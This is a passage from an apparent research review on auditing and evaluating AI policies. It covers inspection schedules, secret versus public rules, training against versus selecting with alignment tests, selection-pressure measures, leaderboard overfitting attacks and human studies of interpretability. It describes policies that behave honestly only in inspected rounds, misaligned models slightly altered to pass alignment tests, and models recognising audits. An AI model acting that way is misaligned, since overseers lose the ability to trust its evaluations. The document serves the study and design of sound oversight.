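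These models assume that people know the inspection rate. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also consider a concealed audit, in which people act on their own estimate of the rate. If people underestimate it, more of them cheat, so concealment deters no more than an announcement would at the same inspection cost. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti allow that concealment might help through effects their model leaves out, such as a dislike of unknown odds. The argument also assumes that nobody overestimates the rate. Staff at a clinic who fear an inspection might, though probably not after several years without one.

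Whether to hide which cases the auditor will inspect can depend on how many the auditor can inspect. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams to police patrols. Suppose there are ten roads, speeding on a road gains a driver 10 and the fine is 50. If the police hide three patrols, the risk on each road is 30 per cent and drivers slow down everywhere. Announcing the locations would slow them on only three roads. If the police have only one patrol, hiding it creates a 10 per cent risk, which deters nobody, whereas announcing it slows drivers on its own road. Lazear concludes that schools should announce exactly what a test requires to students who find learning difficult and set a vaguer standard for more able students.

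An auditor with few inspections or weak penalties may therefore do better to announce a narrow check. Concentrating inspections in time can work the same way. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that random bursts of intensive policing can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime. In the clinic example, inspecting 11 per cent of records every week would deter no cheating, but inspecting 22 per cent in alternate weeks, and announcing which weeks, would deter it half the time.

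Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate what happens when a firm knows the timetable. The firm reports a measure, such as an error rate, in each of 12 rounds. In the rounds it inspects, the auditor compares the report m with the true value and flags a gap larger than

1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

where n is the number of cases behind the report. For a report of 0.5, this margin is 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100.

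Burnat and Davidson tested five ways of misreporting against five audit policies, with 30 simulated runs for each combination they report. A firm that added 0.05 to every report went undetected for an average of 1.3 rounds when the auditor inspected four rounds picked at random, two when the auditor inspected every third round, and five when the auditor inspected only once. A firm that knew the schedule, reported honestly in the inspected rounds and added 0.05 in the others escaped detection under all five policies. Under one of these policies, the auditor would have inspected every round after finding a suspicious gap, but no inspection found one.

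When the auditor kept the random schedule private, the firm that inflated every report failed an inspection in all 30 runs. A firm that guessed which four rounds the auditor would choose, and reported honestly in those, also failed in all 30. There are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12, so a guess has almost no chance of matching. The benchmark shows that a private schedule makes detection likely, but it cannot show whether the schedule deters misreporting, because the simulated firms have no gains or losses and never change their plans. The firm that inflated every report misreported as much in uninspected rounds under the private schedule as the schedule-aware firm did under the public one.

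Another firm avoided detection without knowing the schedule. It based its reports on 100 cases instead of 1,000, which widened the margin enough to hide a gap of 0.05 in any round. A simple public rule that every report must cover at least 500 cases exposed the firm at the first inspection. No other policy exposed it, including the one that responded to suspicion with more inspections. But the rule would also flag a firm that really had only a few hundred cases.

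### Hiding the rule

A secret rule goes further, because the other side does not know what the auditor will measure. The idea is old: Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they could not tell which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when such uncertainty helps. An employee divides effort between two tasks and privately knows which is easier, while the employer wants a balance. With announced pay formulas, even a menu of them, the employer cannot get every kind of employee to work on both tasks. The alternative is to toss a coin between two formulas after the work is done:

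pay = a + b(x₁ + kx₂) or pay = a + b(x₂ + kx₁)

Here x₁ and x₂ are measured performance on the two tasks, and k is less than 1, so each formula favours a different task. An employee who dislikes risk will work on both tasks, to be reasonably well paid whichever formula applies.

The employer has to compensate the employee for bearing that risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that the coin toss can still beat every announced scheme if the employer values balance enough and one of these conditions also holds: one task is only slightly easier than the other; the employee is very averse to risk and performance is measured accurately; or measurement errors are small or nearly identical across the tasks. It does worse than an announced scheme if the employer knows which task is easier, if the employee does not mind risk much, or if balance matters little. Even when the coin toss works better, the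 employee knows both formulas in advance, so the result supports drawing secretly from a public list of rules, not keeping the rules secret.

A wholly secret rule has serious drawbacks. Someone who fails cannot contest it, whereas anyone could dispute the Phoenix auditors' published way of counting waits. Honest parties also cannot prepare for it. A clinic that does not know the auditor will consult its telephone log may not keep one, and may then appear to be hiding something.

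Secrecy can hurt the party that imposes it. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the price of opacity as the extra prediction error that a decision-maker, such as a lender, incurs by hiding its rule, and they give a condition under which it is positive. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that the price can also be negative, in which case hiding the rule reduces error. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) explains that openness can help because applicants are not pure adversaries and respond predictably to a rule they can see.

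People also piece together a hidden rule from past decisions. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), applicants respond to a weighted average of earlier rules, and hiding the current one can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ reflects how much weight older rules carry. This is a factor of ten when γ is 0.9. Some applicants will also know more than others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes earlier work in which people learn only from the results of others like themselves, which produces unfair differences between groups. These models concern a score that nobody verifies, so they are stronger evidence against hiding the rule than against hiding which records an auditor will check.

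An auditor can get most of the benefit of secrecy by making the rule public and keeping only the test cases secret. The clinic's auditor could publish the definition of a wait, the number of patients to interview and the penalty for false dates, but keep the patients' names private until the interviews. The clinic could then examine and dispute those cases. The auditor would need a fresh sample each time, because secret cases lose their value when reused.

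Keeping the cases secret does not help if an exploit passes the rule in every case. The auditor can then publish several rules and pick one at random. Suppose a developer is choosing between the honest policy and the three exploits from the earlier table, and the penalty for discovery is 50 on the same scale as the proxy score.

| Exploit | Gain in proxy score over the honest policy | Check that catches it | Chance of running that check needed to deter |
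|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20 | Check 1 | more than 40% |
| C | 18 | Check 2 | more than 36% |
| D | 10 | Check 3 | more than 20% |

The chances add up to 96 per cent, so the auditor can deter all three exploits with a single check per audit, chosen with those odds. Equal odds would give each exploit an expected cost of 16.7, and B and C would still be profitable. Blocki and colleagues find the same pattern in the hospital's best strategy when the hospital uses punishment and inspection is less than certain. Each target the hospital inspects is as attractive to the cheat as the one the cheat picks, because inspecting it any more would use up inspections that would do more good elsewhere. They assume that the cheat knows these odds, following the principle from computer security that a protection should work even when everyone knows how it works.

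Choosing which exploits to cover is difficult when there are many of them and a hard limit on inspections. Someone with two ways to cheat will stop only if both are too risky, so covering one may achieve nothing. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best combination of exploits to cover is then NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently. If the auditor can instead buy as many inspections as are worth their price, the deterrence problem can again be solved efficiently.

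### Who responds to the threat of an audit

Deterrence works only on someone who expects the audit and wants to avoid its consequences. A company that develops a scheduling policy can be deterred because it could lose sales or pay a fine, and it can respond by changing how it trains the policy. The policy itself may have no expectations. If it only maps requests to dates, announcing a 20 per cent inspection rate will not change what it does. Its behaviour will change only if audit results affect its training or the developer's choice between versions.

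If the developer subtracts penalties from the training reward, as in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, the inequality g > p × L applies again, because training favours whatever earns more on average. But the policy can learn only from penalties it encounters. Suppose an exploit gains 10 and each exploiting episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a penalty of 20,000. The expected penalty is 20, which would deter a company that calculated it, but a training run with 500 exploiting episodes has a 61 per cent chance of incurring no penalty. Das and colleagues prove that an auditor can inspect less often when penalties rise, but this depends on people anticipating the penalties.

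Tossing a coin between pay formulas does not have the same benefit in ordinary training either. An algorithm that maximises average reward is risk-neutral, so it treats the two formulas as their equally weighted average and favours whatever earns reward most easily. The uncertainty would encourage balanced effort only if the developer also penalised variation in reward.

Using audits to choose among finished policies removes some bad policies but does not deter bad behaviour. If all twenty candidates register patients late, even a perfect audit leaves the developer with nothing to release.

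A policy that models its own evaluation could in principle respond to a threat, but it could also behave well only when it recognises a test, as the schedule-aware firm did. An auditor can make tests harder to recognise by drawing cases from completed work, so that nothing distinguishes them when the policy acts. Setting the inspection rate is more difficult, because the right rate depends on what the policy would gain by cheating and lose if discovered, and the auditor may know neither.

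## Theory: testing, selecting and training are different uses of a check

A developer who cannot keep a policy from exploiting its proxy can still test the finished policy and discard the policy if it fails. The developer could instead turn the test into a training penalty, which takes fewer resources than starting again. In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that these two uses give very different results.

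### Discarding failures and training them away

In MacDermott's example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an AI system, but only one idea in ten produces an aligned system, meaning one that pursues what its developer wants. The developer also has a test that 90 per cent of aligned systems and 10 per cent of misaligned ones pass. The test is easy to circumvent, because for any misaligned system that fails, a tiny change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would make it pass but leave it misaligned.

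Suppose the developer saves the test for the end, throws away any candidate that fails and trains another from an idea picked at random. Of every 100 candidates, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned and 9 of those pass too. A candidate that passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned.

If the developer penalises candidates during training for failing the test, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is the tiny change that lets a misaligned candidate pass. Nearly every candidate then passes, and only about 10 per cent of them are aligned. The 50 per cent figure follows directly from the assumptions, but MacDermott offers the 10 per cent as a judgement because the result depends on the path that training takes.

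He compares two people who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker and test for this by asking people to translate one sentence. One stops passers-by at random, and the first to translate it correctly probably does speak French. The other puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money.

MacDermott responds to the view that a developer who detects misalignment must either pause AI development or train against the detector. He accepts that saving a test for the end may not help much. If 1 per cent of candidates are aligned, and aligned candidates are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a candidate that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned.

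The calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (share of aligned candidates that pass ÷ share of misaligned candidates that pass)

In the main example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio in brackets is 9, so the odds after a pass are even. The table varies these assumptions.

| Use of the test | Aligned candidates | Aligned candidates that pass | Misaligned candidates that pass | Passing candidates that are aligned | Candidates trained per pass |
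|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved for the end | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Saved for the end, with spillover | 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% | 2.8 |
| Two independent tests saved for the end | 10% | 81% | 1% | 90% | 11 |
| Part of training | 10% | nearly all | nearly all | about 10% | about 1 |

In the second row, spillover lets more misaligned candidates pass. This is not inevitable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that new detectors could still pick up dishonesty in models trained against similar detectors. The third row depends on the two tests making independent errors.

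A developer might not notice the problem because, as the last column shows, passing gets easier as the test gets worse. A fall in the number of failures could therefore come from better candidates or from a weaker test.

### When training on a check can pay

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that the odds formula has two factors and that training on a check can change both. If training on the check made it useless but raised the aligned share of candidates from 10 to 60 per cent, the developer would do better than if it had saved the check for the end. This might happen if a model's values form early and then persist. A weak model that cannot yet fake its answers might learn the values the developer wants from this training and keep them as it becomes more capable.

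The reply adds that a developer whose training runs cost $10 billion each may not be able to afford many failures. With MacDermott's figures, a developer who can pay for five runs has a 37 per cent chance of getting no candidate that passes, and may then feel pressure to release one that failed.

Training on a badly chosen check can be worse than having no check. The reply gives the example of rewarding a model for confessing few mistakes. A mostly aligned model with some small faults would have a harder time earning this reward than a misaligned model that never admits to anything.

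These objections defeat any general rule against training on a check. But a developer who trains on one can no longer use it to tell whether the aligned share is 60 per cent or 10, because nearly every candidate passes in both cases. The case for training on a check is therefore stronger when the developer has another good check in reserve. One proposal from online discussion of this problem was to train on almost none of the available checks, use some to improve the training method and keep the best for a final warning.

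### Correlated ideas, adjusted recipes and top scores

MacDermott's calculation treats each idea as an independent draw. A commenter objected that the ideas probably succeed or fail together, because many will work if alignment turns out to be easy and almost none will if it turns out to be hard.

In the extreme case, there is a 10 per cent chance that every idea works and a 90 per cent chance that none does. A candidate that passes at the first attempt has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If the first candidate fails and the second passes, the chance is 10 per cent, and if the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1 per cent. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass even if no idea works, so the procedure has a 10 per cent chance of producing an aligned system, the same as without the test.

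An auditor should therefore ask how many candidates failed before this one passed. The number makes no difference if the ideas behind them are independent, but if they are correlated, it can matter more than the pass. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes the general point that every failure on a good test should lower the developer's opinion of the remaining ideas.

Developers also usually use a failed result to decide what to change, as MacDermott acknowledges, rather than picking a new idea at random. If a change to the training recipe doubles the aligned share to 20 per cent and leaves the test as good as before, a candidate that passes has a 69 per cent chance of being aligned. If the change instead leaves the aligned share alone but half of the misaligned candidates that would have failed now pass, the chance is 15 per cent. The developer sees more passes in both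 cases, and needs a check that played no part in the adjustments to tell which change occurred.

AI agents can now make such adjustments quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), twelve agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for seven days, retraining a model to improve its results in an automated audit. The audit scored ten problems at once, including deception and harmful advice. Scoring them separately would have taken 30 to 50 evaluations for every version, which would have been too slow for repeated attempts. The paper warns that if the model can recognise the audit, the score may measure how well it detects tests rather than how safe it is.

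MacDermott's developer accepts any candidate that passes, whereas most developers want the highest score. Selecting for the highest score gives more weight to the test's errors. Suppose one candidate in 100 is misaligned and has found a way to get full marks, which no other candidate manages. A developer who accepts the first candidate to pass has about a 6 per cent chance of choosing a misaligned one of this kind. A developer who trains 100 candidates and keeps the top scorer has a 63 per cent chance, which rises to 95 per cent with 300 candidates.

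When no candidate can game the check, choosing the one with the top score often does little harm. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined how often searches for the best training settings replaced an earlier choice with one that had a better validation score but did worse on new data. About 60 per cent of the searches showed no such loss.

### Measuring selection pressure

Researchers can measure how hard selection has pushed by comparing the chance of getting each candidate before and after it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the candidates that selection produces, of

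log(probability after selection ÷ probability before selection)

Redrawing until a candidate passes removes the failures and multiplies the probability of every passing candidate by 1/(pass rate). The divergence is therefore ln(1/(pass rate)), measured in nats. In MacDermott's example, the pass rate is 18 per cent, so the divergence is 1.7 nats.

Keeping the top scorer out of n candidates, known as best-of-n, costs at most

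log n − (n − 1)/n

or 1.4 nats for ten candidates. Researchers long treated this expression as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper limit, which is close to the true figure when the n candidates are unlikely to include repeats. If a model can give only two answers, each equally likely, the true figure never exceeds 0.7 nats, however large n is.

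Redrawing and best-of-ten selection apply little pressure. In MacDermott's example, redrawing makes any particular exploit at most 5.6 times as common, so an exploit found in one candidate in 10,000 will turn up in at most about one passing candidate in 1,800. Best-of-ten selection makes it at most ten times as common. Selecting from a fixed pool cannot produce an exploit that no candidate in the pool has.

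Training has no such limit, because each step starts from the result of the last one and can make behavior common that the original policy would almost never have shown. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning on language models. Without a penalty on divergence from the original policy, that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement learning steps. Under best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n, reaching about 6 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Reaching 30 nats this way would take about ten trillion answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes the divergence as much higher in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n.

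Gao and colleagues chose among a model's answers, whereas MacDermott's developer chooses among whole models, so a nat in one setting does not correspond to a nat in the other. The two methods still accumulate pressure differently in both settings, because a developer can train only a limited number of complete models.

Even a few nats can be enough to exploit a weak check. Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller models to imitate it, and then selected or trained answers to please the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell under both methods. For best-of-n, the score followed

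d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β are constants that they fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and any further selection lowers it. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The constant β was smaller for larger imitators, so a richer evaluator lost less to exploitation.

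Reinforcement learning needed more nats of KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same damage. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using the divergence to compare methods. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting any score, while a well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly and add little divergence.

The divergence is also an average, so it can be low even when a rare exploit becomes much more common. Best-of-ten has a lower divergence than redrawing in MacDermott's example (1.4 nats against 1.7), but it can make a rare exploit ten times as common, compared with 5.6 times for redrawing. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives limits for the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that can put more weight on the largest increases. For the measure that gives those increases the most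 weight, the limit for best-of-n is log n, or 2.3 nats for ten candidates, while the figure for redrawing stays at 1.7. An auditor worried about rare but serious exploits should use measures at or near this extreme.

### How reuse wears out a test set

All of these figures apply to candidates from a fixed source. If developers instead use each result to design the next candidate, they gradually fit their candidates to the particular cases in the test.

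Suppose an auditor measures the accuracy of k policies on the same n cases. If the developer chose all the policies before seeing any results, the largest error in measured accuracy is of order √((log k)/n), which grows very slowly with k. With 4,000 cases, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the result for one policy is within 2.1 percentage points of its true accuracy. For the results of 1,000 policies all to be within the margin with the same confidence, the margin is 3.6 points.

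If each policy can depend on earlier results, the error can reach order √(k/n). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how with an attack on a machine-learning competition in which entrants submit yes-or-no answers and see their score on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits k sets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent, and submits their majority answer to each question as the final entry. On average, the kept sets are right slightly more often than chance on the leaderboard's questions, and the majority vote adds up these advantages. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the final entry should score about 61 per cent on the leaderboard but 50 per cent on new questions, because the attacker knows nothing about the subject.

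The attack works whenever the published scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions. Kaggle, the company whose competitions Blum and Hardt studied, rounded scores to five decimal places, far too finely to prevent the attack.

### Two ways to make a test set last

The two best-known remedies both limit how much each answer reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout, which puts a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out cases. The analyst can examine the training data freely, but submits a result, such as a policy's accuracy, to the program to check it.

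1. It calculates the result on the training data and on the held-out cases.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. The program adds a little random noise to the threshold so that the analyst cannot work out exactly where it lies.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
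4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise ensures that no answer depends much on any single held-out case. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with n held-out cases, the program can accurately answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of large discrepancies grows more slowly than n². An analyst whose results mostly hold up can therefore reuse the same cases for a very large number of questions.

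The first experiment tested Thresholdout on data in which no attribute was related to the label. Each of 20,000 cases had 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin toss. The analyst used half the cases for training and half as a holdout, chose 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves, and combined them into a rule. With an ordinary holdout, this rule scored more than 63 per cent on the held-out cases, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent. With Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted the held-out cases. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were related to the label, and the analyst could still build a good rule using Thresholdout. The experiments used less noise than the proof requires, so they support the method in practice but do not test its guarantee.

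The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's alternative, is simpler. It records the best score so far. If a new entry beats that score by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the organiser republishes the old best score, and the entrant learns only that the new entry was not a clear improvement.

With a margin of 2 percentage points, the best score can improve at most about 50 times, however many entries people submit, so there are relatively few possible histories of published scores. The proof treats every entry that could arise under any of these histories as if the entrant had fixed it in advance, which brings back the slow logarithmic growth. The error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This guarantee covers only the best score, since the Ladder does not estimate the accuracy of the entries it rejects.

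Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin from the data. In simulations with 4,000 leaderboard questions, the majority-vote attack greatly inflated scores under Kaggle's system but had little effect under the Ladder. They then replayed 1,785 real entries from a Kaggle competition on judging photographs. The ranking hardly changed, and the few differences in the top ten were not statistically significant.

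The Ladder is also easy to verify, because an auditor can recompute every published score from the entries. Recomputing Thresholdout's answers also requires a record of the program's random numbers, but Thresholdout can check many kinds of result, not just the best score.

The Ladder is weaker if one entrant holds several accounts, each with its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy can then rise in proportion to the number of accounts. An auditor who uses the Ladder on a company should therefore keep one record for the whole company rather than one for each team.

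### What happened on real leaderboards

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019), the first large study of leaderboard reuse, compared public and final rankings in 120 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Researchers previously thought that reuse had damaged many leaderboards. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reported that Kaggle's final tests, which used new data, frequently revealed significant overfitting to the public leaderboard.

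Other researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to the review in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), accuracy fell by 3 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 per cent on ImageNet. But the models ranked in roughly the same order as before, and differences between the old and new images largely explained the fall.

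Fregonara and colleagues then deliberately broke the rule against tuning on test data. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, trying 30 combinations of settings at a time, and chose the best combination using either a separate validation set or the test set. Tuning on the test set raised the reported scores of all 40 types of model, but often by less than the variation from other sources, such as how the data were split. When they tuned every model on the test set, the rankings barely changed.

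Several things probably explain why reuse has done less damage than the theory allows. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds that tests with many possible answers to each question are harder to overfit. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test only to see whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

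This is more reassuring for researchers who compare models than for auditors. The entrants in these studies were mostly trying to build good models, and Fregonara and colleagues tried only 30 combinations at a time. They also cite a single model that, after being deliberately tuned on the test set, reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body. Stable rankings also help little when an auditor must decide whether one policy meets a fixed standard, because a score inflated by two points can turn a fail into a pass.

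### A guarantee for sealed audits

If an optimiser actively pursues an audit score, the auditor needs a limit on how far the score can mislead. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove one for an agent that earns a reward whenever its loss on an audit falls. The loss measures how badly the agent's model predicts the audit's cases. The reward for each step is the loss before it minus the loss after it, so the agent has to pay back its reward whenever the loss rises. When these rewards are added up, all the intermediate losses cancel, leaving

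total reward = loss at the start − loss at the end

An agent cannot increase this total by going round in circles. However, the auditor can measure the loss only on a finite panel of cases, not on every case that might arise. Suppose that the panel's figure is within Δ of the true loss for every model that the agent could reach. Then

apparent gain ≤ true gain + 2Δ

The proof uses only the starting and final losses. The panel can overstate the starting loss by at most Δ and understate the final loss by at most Δ, so it can overstate the gain by at most 2Δ. If the measured loss falls from 3.0 to 2.0 and Δ is 0.1, the true gain is at least 0.8, however many steps the agent took. Mittal and Gupta checked this argument with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

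The difficulty lies in keeping Δ small. For N possible models, n cases and losses between 0 and R, Δ is at most

R × √(log(2N/δ)/(2n))

with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 models, 4,000 cases and losses between 0 and 1, this gives the same margin of 3.6 percentage points as before. But N must include every model that the agent might reach under any feedback, not only those it actually tries. If the agent can reach models that memorise the panel, Δ becomes so large that the guarantee is worthless.

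Mittal and Gupta test what happens when each of the conditions fails. If the auditor rewards improvements but does not penalize setbacks, an agent can alternate between a good model and a bad one and collect a reward each time it recovers. In their experiment, such an agent earned a total reward of 1.42 while its loss got slightly worse. If the agent selects the data it is scored on, there is no fixed loss to compare against. In that test, the score overstated progress by a factor of about 40. When they trained a model directly on a panel of 24 cases, its apparent gain was 2.39, but its results on new cases worsened by 1.50.

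They also tested what happens when a panel is reused. An attacker proposed 8,000 changes to a model, seeing only the resulting audit score on the same 200 cases each time. The apparent gain exceeded the gain on new cases by 3.24, about twice their calculated limit of 1.64 for 2Δ. This does not contradict the theorem, because the feedback had led the attacker to models for which the panel's error was much larger than the calculated Δ.

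Four ways of releasing the scores kept the excess below the limit in all 20 repetitions. Scoring each proposal on a fresh random part of the panel reduced it to 1.37, still a large overstatement. The Ladder, rounding the scores, and releasing only one score at the end each reduced it to zero. A larger panel also worked. The attacker exceeded the limit every time with 800 cases or fewer, and never with 3,200 or more. These results cover only one form of attack, and whether rounding works depends on how coarse it is, as Kaggle's five decimal places show. Releasing a single score at the end is the safest of the four, because the attacker gets no feedback.

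The theorem protects the loss that the audit measures, but Mittal and Gupta stress that it cannot certify that an audit captures everything a deployer cares about. If the clinic's auditor timed a sealed panel of patients from registration, the drop from 40 days to 2 achieved by registering patients late would count as a true gain under the theorem.

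## Studies of people: whether simple checks help auditors find faults

A person has to notice that the clinic starts its clock on the wrong day, because theorems about sealed panels can't reveal that fault. One argument for simple checks is that people should notice more when they can follow what a check does. Researchers have tested this idea on people, though mostly with predictive models and AI advice rather than audit diagnostics.

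These studies measure three abilities that are easy to confuse: predicting what a model or rule will output, noticing when the output is wrong, and knowing how far to trust it. An auditor who knows that the clinic's recorded wait runs from registration to visit can predict every figure in its report without suspecting that the policy registers requests late.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

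Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants could see the weight the model gave to each feature, while others saw only its predictions. The two models made the same predictions for almost every apartment, so little varied except the presentation.

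In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Following either model more closely would have helped, because both were more accurate than the participants.

To test whether people catch mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom without accounting for the odd layout, so their price for the apartment was far too high. People who could see the models' weights corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave the same result.

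Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw a model, and visible weights no longer made a difference. In the fourth, with 800 people, the disadvantage of visible weights returned, but it essentially disappeared among people who were also warned about the unusual layout. An auditor could use both remedies by estimating what a figure ought to be before opening the report and having software flag unusual cases.

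Visible weights did help the researchers, who designed the odd apartment after seeing how much extra bathrooms raised the model's price estimate. Auditors also look for inputs that make a model fail, so in this respect they resemble the researchers more than the participants. The experiments did not test whether seeing a model's weights helps people who are trying to make it fail.

Other studies suggest that transparency often makes little difference. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who saw a model's workings made slightly smaller errors on average than people who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found that even completely correct explanations did not ensure that people could predict a model's output.

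### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured what makes a written rule hard to use. They recruited 900 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed the results of 367. Most of those excluded had failed practice questions. The rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

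Adding newly defined concepts slowed people down most, by around 20 seconds per question. Making the rules longer added around 10 seconds, and repeating the same terms added a few seconds at most. People also took about 8 seconds longer for meals and 13 for medicines when a rule defined a concept separately and then referred to it by name, rather than spelling it out where it was needed. On this evidence, an auditor should be able to apply "count the days from the patient's first call to the visit" faster than a rule that first defines an "effective request date" and an "adjusted wait".

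None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. However, Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and kept only people who could already do the task. An auditor with a deadline might make mistakes instead of taking longer.

People were also less accurate, and usually slower, when asked whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer than when asked to predict a recommendation. An auditor faces the same kind of question when working out what the clinic's score would be if the clinic registered every request on arrival. The auditor would do better to have software recalculate the score.

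Lage and colleagues also asked people to verify recommendations, but participants only had to check whether a recommendation followed from the rule. They could answer every such question correctly even if the rule prescribed the wrong medicine.

### Understanding a check and verifying its result

Understanding how a check arrives at its result is different from verifying that the result is right in a particular case, and an auditor can do either without the other. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation of AI advice improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the advice.

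In one of their examples, a person has to decide whether a maze has a way through. If the AI answers yes and highlights a path, the person can trace it quickly without knowing how the AI found it. If the AI instead listed the features of the maze that influenced its answer, the person would learn something about the AI but would still have to solve the maze.

Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such improvement. The remaining three did, but people improved just as clearly over either alone when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five successes, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations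 after the results were known. They limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that explanations of a model's reasoning may help auditors judge how it will behave in new situations.

A complex check that is easy to use when it finds a fault can still be hard to trust when it finds none. In the maze example, a valid path proves that there is a way through, but an invalid path does not prove that there is none. Similarly, if a complex detector flags a patient whose request the clinic held back, the auditor can confirm this by calling the patient, without understanding the detector. If the detector flags nobody, the auditor has no one to call and must rely on the detector's past performance.

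By contrast, anyone can understand the clinic's average recorded wait and recalculate it from the register, but recalculating it would only confirm a misleading figure.

### Knowing when to trust advice

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis.

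Part of this gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it set out its reasoning and 75 per cent when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice was equally good in every format, the reasoning had no significant benefit. However, that restriction also removed cases where AI help had made a larger difference.

The reasoning also did little to help radiologists reject bad advice. They followed a wrong diagnosis about 30 per cent of the time when they saw the reasoning, and 25 to 31 per cent of the time when they saw only the diagnosis. They did much worse with the list of alternatives, following its top suggestion in 63 to 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong.

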